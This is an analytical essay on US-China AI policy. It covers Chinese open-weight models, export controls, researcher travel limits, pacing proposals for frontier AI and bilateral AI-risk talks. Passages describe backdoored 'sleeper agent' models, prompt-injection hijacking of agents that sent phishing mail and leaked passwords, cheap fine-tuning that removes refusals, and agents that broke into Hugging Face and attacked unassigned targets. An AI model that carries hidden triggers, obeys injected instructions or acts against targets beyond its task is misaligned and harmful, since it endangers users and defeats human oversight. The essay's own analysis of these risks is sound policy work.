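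A deliberate trap could be much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a buyer who did not know the trigger would have seen an ordinary model. The experiment shows that a developer could hide such a trap, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has. Running the weights locally does not remove the trap, but a company can review the code that a model writes and limit what the model may do.

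"Weak safeguards" covers two problems. The first affects the company using the model. Attackers can hide instructions in emails or web pages, and a weak AI agent that reads them will obey. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords, and agents based on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the malicious instructions. That figure comes from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better or worse. Running the model on American servers doesn't prevent hijacking, and a hijacked agent could send out the data that the company kept at home to protect. Remler complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after their release, and wants an assessment within 72 hours of a model's release.

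The second problem is that a model may help its own user do harm. According to the House report, a modification costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. This is serious, but it has almost nothing to do with American businesses such as Airbnb or DoorDash, because a criminal can download the weights whatever they do. American open-weight models can also be modified in a similar way.

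Companies that have downloaded a Chinese model also still depend on future releases, because they may want next year's version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, Airbnb's assistant would keep working, but Anysphere would need another base for its next model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could continue much as before. American companies depend on Chinese releases much less than China depends on Nvidia. An American company that uses a closed American model also depends on somebody else's permission, as Fable's customers discovered in June.

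### The case against restricting them

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement of 24 July, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google had not signed when Constantin (2026) covered the launch in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Both signed later, but Anthropic is not on the list.

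The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would miss in a closed one, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The shutdown of Fable and Mythos six weeks earlier had strengthened the last point.

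Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. More importantly, the statement never mentions China. It makes a good case for open-weight models but does not explain why a power company should be free to use one from Zhipu. A reader could accept every argument in it and still support the committees' recommendations.

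A broad ban on open Chinese models would raise First Amendment problems. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is protected speech. Whether model weights are speech is less clear, because no person can read them. Americans also have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver mail it considered "communist political propaganda".

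The government's best precedent for banning private use of Chinese models is the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or see the app banned. But the Court relied on TikTok's collection of data from some 170 million Americans, and a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers sends no data to its developer. The proposed limits on federal systems are easier to defend in court than a private ban would be, because the government has much more freedom over what it buys for itself.

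The practical objection is that American companies would have little to switch to. The committees themselves found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted roughly twenty American laboratories releasing good models in 2025 and about as many Chinese ones, but many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report, so the shortage may be easing, but one strong model does not give companies as much choice as the six Chinese ones.

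Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, make the same point about cost. They called the inquiry political and said it would raise prices for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about prices. At January rates, a company spending $1 million a year on Kimi K2.5 would have paid about $4 million to use GPT-5.2 instead.

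A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models as alternatives to Chinese ones and publicise the risks of the Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Combined with the proposed bill of materials, this approach seems to fit the evidence better than a general ban. Anysphere's customers could not weigh these risks while they did not know whose model they were using. Rules about hijacking and code review should apply to every model, because American models can fail in the same ways.

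### Shared papers and shared researchers

Researchers in the two countries also still work together, though less than would be expected given how many of them there are. Stanford's *AI Index* found that the number of joint American-Chinese papers on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, when it was higher than for any other pair of countries. Growth had slowed to 2.1 per cent in the last year of that period.

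*Wired* later examined NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 per cent) had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) the year before. Formal collaboration at this conference is therefore steady but small. Researchers in the two countries rely on each other's published work much more than they write together. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 NeurIPS papers with American authors.

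The movement of researchers is a stronger tie. Many leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and most who come seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Experienced researchers know things that papers seldom explain, such as which approaches failed and how to rescue a training run. Losing these researchers would therefore hurt American laboratories more than losing the 141 joint papers.

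China depends less on this exchange of researchers than it used to. MacroPolo found that 28 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11 per cent in 2019, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. In a 2025 study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers, Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only about a quarter had been at an American institution, and most of those had since returned to China. American visa rules could therefore hurt American laboratories more than DeepSeek, which already recruits most of its staff at home.

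## How Beijing protects and restricts its own AI developers

Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China and work there, and the Chinese government wants them to stay. During 2026 it restricted foreign travel by some leading AI researchers, ordered Meta to give up a Chinese-founded start-up, and proposed export controls on AI technology. Like officials in Washington, officials in Beijing worry that a rival will use their country's best technology against it. They also worry that the rival will cut off technology China still needs.

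### How Chinese policy describes the danger

In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Like Biden's Executive Order 14110, it warns about weapons of mass destruction and automated hacking. It also warns that other countries might use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools, a danger Biden's order did not mention. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should master high-end chips and basic software and build AI systems under its own control.

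The commerce ministry gave its reasons for the new export controls in an official interview, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malware against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said that AI must stay under human control. It also said the revision was routine and targeted no country.

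The second claim is harder to accept. China has revised its catalogue of controlled technologies several times since 2001, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the previous revision added battery manufacturing. But in August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. Two people told Reuters that the authorities this time also feared Washington might use the American model Claude Mythos against Chinese interests, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

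### The export controls proposed in October 2026

Citing three anonymous sources, Reuters first reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to AI models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and open models, and two said the limits might apply only to future models. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that regulators were also consulting chip companies, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted.

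The official draft, released on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones. The prohibited group would include AI for generating malware and, according to Global Times, the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

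For restricted models, the draft distinguishes between ways of reaching foreign customers:

- Selling access through an API, app or website does not count as an export. Neither does running a small version on the customer's own device.
- Installing the model locally abroad does count. The licence would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company using its own cloud.
- Publishing the technology as open source would also get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would come almost as soon as a company applied.
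- Technology that is already public falls outside the controls.

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, required a licence before a foreigner could put a question to Fable. China's draft is closer to Biden's Diffusion Rule, which controlled copies of a model's weights but not its answers. The Commerce Department formally rescinded that rule on 19 November, according to Hamamoto (2026). If Beijing adopts its draft, China will have a standing export rule for AI models and the United States will not.

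One part, a registration requirement, is already in force. Under 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry's announcement, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreigner take control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. Registration lets officials see who is selling what before they settle the final rules. It is not a ban, as Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stresses in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

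### Researchers and stolen secrets

Bloomberg first reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. These press reports rely on unnamed sources and do not describe a general ban.

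A published State Council regulation, in force since 15 September, also lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) describes the regulation as requiring a violation. The reported travel approvals go further, because they apply to people who have done nothing wrong.

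Restricting travel abroad may keep secrets in China for a while, but it gives young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Bloomberg made the same point, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The restrictions also give researchers who have already moved to California less reason to return.

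Only one of Reuters' sources said officials had discussed treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and the ministry's October announcement does not include the plan. But since 2021 it has been a crime in China to steal trade secrets for any foreign organisation or person, with more than five years in prison for serious cases. In the United States, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but the judge overturned those convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Under China's law, an engineer who copied files for a start-up in California could be convicted without proof that they knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

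### Foreign buyers and investors

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, a maker of AI agents, for about $2 billion. Manus was founded in China but had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), and in April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Reuters' sources said the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups had broken export-control law by moving abroad.

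Founders had used such moves to reach foreign customers and investors, and the Manus order makes that much riskier. In June the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. A change of control over listed technology now also has to be registered. According to one of the Reuters sources, officials also discussed limiting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Such limits could hurt companies such as Moonshot more than Alibaba, which can invest its own profits.

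### Pressure not to buy Nvidia chips

Beijing discourages private companies from buying Nvidia's chips mostly through unpublished instructions, known in China as "window guidance", though no published Chinese law forbids the purchases. Bloomberg first reported such guidance on AI chips in September 2024. Beijing's main public step came on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

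In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had orders to keep out the H200. Two weeks later it reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had conditional permission to buy the chip.

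Because the guidance is unpublished, officials can change course that quickly, but developers can't plan around it. The policy guarantees customers for Huawei but hurts model developers, who are already short of computing power. Beijing evidently accepts somewhat slower progress in models in order to depend less on a supplier that Washington controls.

### Selling a model inside China

China's *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials test the model and can withhold acceptance, so in practice filing works much like a licence. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file.

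The tests are largely political. To meet a February 2024 technical standard, providers had to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement, and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95 per cent of another set. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

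Rules on data exports also affect which models people in China can use, because every request to a model hosted in the US sends data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", ordinary personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. A hospital that sent 12,000 patients' records to an American model would need one. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported on 23 September that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude. Anthropic had complained about the same relays, calling them a form of distillation. Chinese regulators have a different reason to object, because the users' data would have left the country.

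American companies mostly stay out of China anyway. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. China's internet filters also block ChatGPT and Gemini. Either side's restrictions would keep most of these models out, so neither government could open the market alone. In 2024, however, Microsoft was still offering OpenAI's models to certain corporate customers in China through Azure. American open-weight models are also easy to download there, though a company that puts one in a public chatbot has to file the service with regulators.

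Some Chinese companies also impose their own restrictions on American tools. Alibaba banned employees from using Anthropic's coding agent starting 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

### The two systems compared

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the best models? | Mostly whoever the developer accepts. The leading companies exclude China. In June 2026 the government barred all foreigners from two models for 18 days. | Foreigners may use APIs and download published weights. Draft rules would require licences for some installations abroad. |
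| Who may work on them? | There is no general nationality rule, but foreigners need visas, and sharing controlled technology with them can require an export licence. | Some leading staff reportedly need permission to travel. By law, officials can stop people who broke technology-export rules from leaving. |
| Who may invest? | A government committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases. Since January 2025 Treasury rules have barred some American investment in Chinese AI. | The planning commission and commerce ministry review foreign purchases. Officials have reportedly discussed limits on who may fund start-ups. |
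| Who reviews a release? | The NSA leads a voluntary review of cyber capability. | The Cyberspace Administration runs a compulsory review of public services, mainly for content. |

The two governments' rules are most alike on investment. Both review foreign purchases of their AI companies, and Washington also blocks some American investment in Chinese ones. Their chip policies reinforce each other, because Washington limits which chips Nvidia may sell to China and Beijing limits which ones Chinese companies may buy.

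Chinese rules restrict whether Chinese citizens may leave the country, while American rules mainly restrict what foreigners may see once they arrive in the United States. An American company can tell an engineer not to take documents abroad, but the US government does not normally require the engineer's children to get permission for a holiday abroad.

The two countries differ most in how they review releases. China's content tests mostly cover what a model says about politics and other sensitive subjects, so a chatbot could pass them and still be excellent at hacking. In the US, the NSA's benchmark doesn't test what a model says about the government. China's review is compulsory but covers only services to the public in China, so a developer that offers no chatbot at home can publish weights for foreigners without review. The October draft would partly close that gap.

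### What limits on foreign access would do to open weights

As drafted, the controls would probably do little damage to the open-weight strategy. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, 19 days after the registration duty began. But the ministry could stop granting licences automatically without a new law. The ban on malware technology could also cause trouble for a general-purpose model that can write working exploits, as K3.1 Pro can.

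Chinese legal experts discussed a stricter system in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Basic open-source tools would need only a filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers could release the most sensitive frontier models only for use in China, or not at all. The proposal is not government policy. Because one person could copy open weights abroad, restricting a model to China would in practice mean keeping it closed.

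The exemption for APIs would not make up for that. American customers who will not send data to Zhipu's servers would not use its models if they were available only through the API. Chinese companies would therefore lose many of the foreign users they had gained by publishing weights, and Amazon and Meta could offer those users an alternative. Companies have reportedly warned regulators that controls would slow innovation and limit adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

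Chinese researchers have proposed tests for restricting technology that would also lead to restraint. According to Personal Learnings, they would restrict a technology only if it is strategically important, China leads the world in it, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere. They would also weigh how much the restriction would hurt China. China's best models still trail the best American ones, so most Chinese models would fail the leadership test. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, its best model would pass that test, and the laboratory would also have a commercial reason to keep its weights private.

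Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* doubts that Chinese open models are about to disappear, but advises users not to count on every future release. Xi called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in July, the same month his officials were discussing limits with Alibaba. The October draft allows for both policies by letting companies keep publishing while giving the ministry a way to stop them.

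## Whether treating AI as a security matter makes countries safer

Washington and Beijing can both now keep AI technology from foreigners at short notice. Whether they should depends on the last premise of the dual-use argument, that restriction does more good than harm. But restriction can mean guarding a model against thieves, refusing to sell chips to a rival or ordering a company to cut off its customers. These policies have different drawbacks, and a country can adopt any one of them without the others.

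### Securitisation and ordinary regulation

*Securitisation* means persuading an audience that an issue is a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). The theory is about how leaders win support for emergency powers, so it applies to real dangers as well as exaggerated ones.

Ordinary regulators weigh a danger against other things people want. A drug regulator publishes its criteria, gives reasons when it refuses a drug, and can lose in court. Ordinary regulation can be enough even for grave dangers. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and governments deal with it through licences, speed limits and crash tests.

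The US Commerce Department has used both private and public measures to regulate AI. Its June letter to Anthropic was private and took effect within hours. Its November rule on rented chips also invokes national security, but the department published it and asked for comments. China has also done both, publishing rules for chatbots and issuing unpublished instructions about Nvidia's chips.

Exceptional measures let governments act quickly. If criminals are using a new model to break into hospitals, officials cannot spend six months consulting the industry. Such urgency justifies acting first and explaining soon afterwards, but the department has still not published its evidence against Fable, months after it lifted the order.

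### The case for security

Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. It says democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Security helps because anyone who steals a model's weights immediately gains that model's capabilities. But security cannot stop a rival from catching up independently, so at most it preserves the lead a developer would have had without theft.

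The value of such a lead depends on how a country uses it. Graylin points out that the American military can take more than a year to certify an AI model. According to reports he cites, planners of the recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If an army needs a year to approve a model, a three-month lead in the laboratory gives it little advantage on the battlefield. Such a lead matters more for hacking, because an intelligence agency could put a new model to work much sooner.

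A lead could also give developers time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on *alignment*, the work of making models reliably do what people intend.

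Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI has sped up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted as a group against targets nobody had told them to attack. He worries that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is his own judgement, and he runs a company whose rivals would also have to slow down under his plan. The more modest claim that researchers can now make good use of extra time does not depend on that forecast.

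Securing a model's weights also keeps its dangerous abilities from criminals, at least for a while. RAND's researchers have made this argument since 2024, and it is strongest when no published model can match the secured one.

Another argument for lab security is that it is essential to agreements between rivals on how they use their models. Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep models above some level of ability away from their armed forces until those models have passed safety tests. If Chinese spies can copy an American model, or American spies a Chinese one, either government could break the promise without training anything that inspectors might notice. A third country that had promised nothing could also steal a model. Theft would matter less under an agreement not to build such models at all, since there would be nothing to steal.

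### The case against

Secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from each other's failures. Amodei's argument for slowing down relies partly on METR's public investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. The models involved in the break-in belonged to OpenAI, so Amodei changed his policy after reading about a competitor's accident. If OpenAI had classified the incident, he might have learned little about it.

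A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still let outsiders examine its behaviour. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Anthropic has begun to do so. The evaluators could report failures without revealing the weights or training methods. But strictly limiting access by project would hinder them, because evaluators who are allowed to see only one project cannot judge the whole company.

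Several critics argue that the United States makes China more hostile by trying to stay ahead in AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead it to arm itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it.

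The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when countries can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Locking a server room in California does not threaten China, but refusing to sell China chips does, because it weakens Chinese industry however China intends to use the chips. The security dilemma is therefore a good argument against denying technology to rivals but a poor one against guarding one's own models.

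Graylin uses game theory to argue for cooperation. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters who work together catch a stag that feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If the chance that the other hunter will help is *p*, hunting the stag yields about 4*p* weeks of food on average, while hunting a hare yields one. Cooperation is the better choice as long as *p* is above one in four. In a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, a player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

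Graylin thinks the commercial side of AI resembles a repeated stag hunt, and the security side a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For repeated games he recommends *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The stag hunt is an imperfect analogy because a lone hunter cannot catch the stag, while one country could build a very powerful AI without the other's help. Tit-for-tat also requires each player to see what the other did, and a skilful theft of model weights may go unnoticed for years. Better security would make such thefts harder, so it could help the cooperation Graylin wants.

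A developer may also use its lead to go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As a remedy, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to help build future ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what such measures would achieve, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

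| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also considered postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued. The estimated delay to dangerous abilities was only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Developers can keep improving their methods during the pause and make up most of the lost time afterwards. An announcement that a company has "slowed down" is therefore of little use unless the company specifies which work has stopped.

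Security policy can also concentrate power in the intelligence agencies that see frontier models first and in the few companies that can afford strict security. Graylin adds that the loudest believers in a decisive race are the AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government funding. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some warnings about dangerous models serve as publicity for companies that need enormous capital. The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their claims, and government testers in Britain and the United States have confirmed much of what the companies reported about their models' cyber abilities.

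Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company, under a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Both are probably right, because a procedure cannot settle whether a model is too dangerous, but it can require officials to give reasons and let somebody else review them.

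Episodes like the June shutdown also hurt allies and give them a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which would undo some of the influence that American leadership was supposed to bring.

### A six-month lead and a three-month delay

A simple scenario shows how several of these arguments interact. An American developer finishes a new model, and its Chinese rival needs six months to match it. The developer considers waiting three months before selling the model or using it in research, so that its staff can test it and improve its safeguards.

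The calculation assumes that the developer makes one month of progress per month of work, that the rival does not slow down, and that a thief can run a stolen copy immediately. It also assumes that a rival with stolen weights could then improve on them at half the developer's speed, because it has fewer chips and less know-how. In the last case, nobody steals anything, but an open-weight developer advances faster than expected and publishes an equal model after three months. The table shows the developer's lead after those three months.

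| What happens | Lead without the delay | Lead with the delay | Who else has an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secure | 6 months | 3 months | Nobody until month six |
| A rival steals the weights on day one | 1.5 months | 1.5 months behind | The thief, from day one |
| An open-weight rival catches up | 3 months | None | Everyone, from month three |

The delay shortens the developer's lead by three months in every case, but the benefit to the developer varies. If the weights stay secure, the developer can finish its safety work before anyone else has such a model and still be ahead afterwards. It could also give the model to selected software maintainers on day one, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. They would then have six months to fix flaws before a rival with an equally capable model could exploit them.

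If a rival steals the weights, the maintainers get no head start, because the thief can run the model without safeguards while the developer is still testing it. The developer's safety work would still protect its own customers and staff, and might reveal faults it could warn others about. But the developer would have lost its lead to a competitor, possibly without knowing it.

Guarding the weights does not affect when the open-weight rival catches up, though better defences against distillation might delay this. Maintainers would have three months to repair flaws instead of six. After that, both attackers and defenders could download an equally capable model without the American developer's permission.

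A developer does not know in advance which of these will happen. Leaving the open-weight case aside, if the chance of theft is *q*, the average lead after a three-month delay is 3(1 − *q*) − 1.5*q* months, which falls to zero when *q* reaches two-thirds. In the earlier example, a developer at RAND's fourth security level had about a 65 per cent chance of losing its weights to ten independent state operations, which would reduce the average lead to almost nothing. The leading American companies are probably below that security level. The threshold depends on how fast the rival is assumed to advance, and would be one-half if the rival could advance as fast as the developer.

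The scenario supports the claim that security makes it safer to slow down, but it also shows how little time security can add. Three months is an eighth to a quarter of the one to two years Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. A developer that waits longer than its lead will fall behind unless its rivals wait too. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If the talks fail, the United States would resume as slowly as it can without losing to China.

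### American and Chinese talks on AI risk

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI risk then declined. Graylin notes that neither government's national AI plan of July 2025 mentioned the other country. But that month, Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Shanghai through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for international limits on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify.

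Official talks resumed on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Their delegations discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the 2026 talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

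Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said that both sides would adopt Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. But the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

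On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

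Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. This covers more than the nuclear agreement of 2024 but is vaguer. Some warships already have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Bessent did not say whether this would count as a "major" action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. China has not confirmed the terms, so outsiders have only the American description of them.

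The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Graylin had warned that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening." The talks went ahead anyway, which suggests that the two countries can discuss AI risk while they compete over chips. It is less certain that they can agree on anything that requires them to give something up. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions to strain relations. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes strong joint action very difficult. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

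### Cooperation between rivals that guard their models

The incident channel is one of the easier forms of cooperation, because a government can warn that an AI agent has escaped without revealing how the agent works. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when they trusted each other little. But a channel helps only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments would benefit from deciding in advance which incidents require an alert and which official must reply. They could start with AI agents that attack systems in the other country, since the victim might otherwise think an accident was deliberate.

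Sharing test methods is harder. A method for testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored would help both countries and give neither much of an advantage. Tasks that measure hacking skill are riskier to share, because a developer could train its models on them. Officials could therefore exchange methods for detecting deception and loss of control but keep their cyber tests private.

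The two countries could help improve each other's security. In the 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Likewise, both governments would be safer if criminals could not steal models from laboratories in either country. Their intelligence agencies may object, since each presumably wants to be able to break into the other's laboratories. But sharing basic advice about protecting weights from criminals would do little to hinder their spying, because most of it is already public.

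Limits on how fast either country develops AI would do the most to allow long delays, and they are the hardest to check. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing any weights, but they could not tell from this whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. To find out, they would need to see some of the software and records, and each government would suspect them of spying. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip controls, and acknowledges that compliance is hard to verify. Chip controls might strengthen the American position in such talks, but China has little reason to declare all its computing power to a government that is trying to reduce it.
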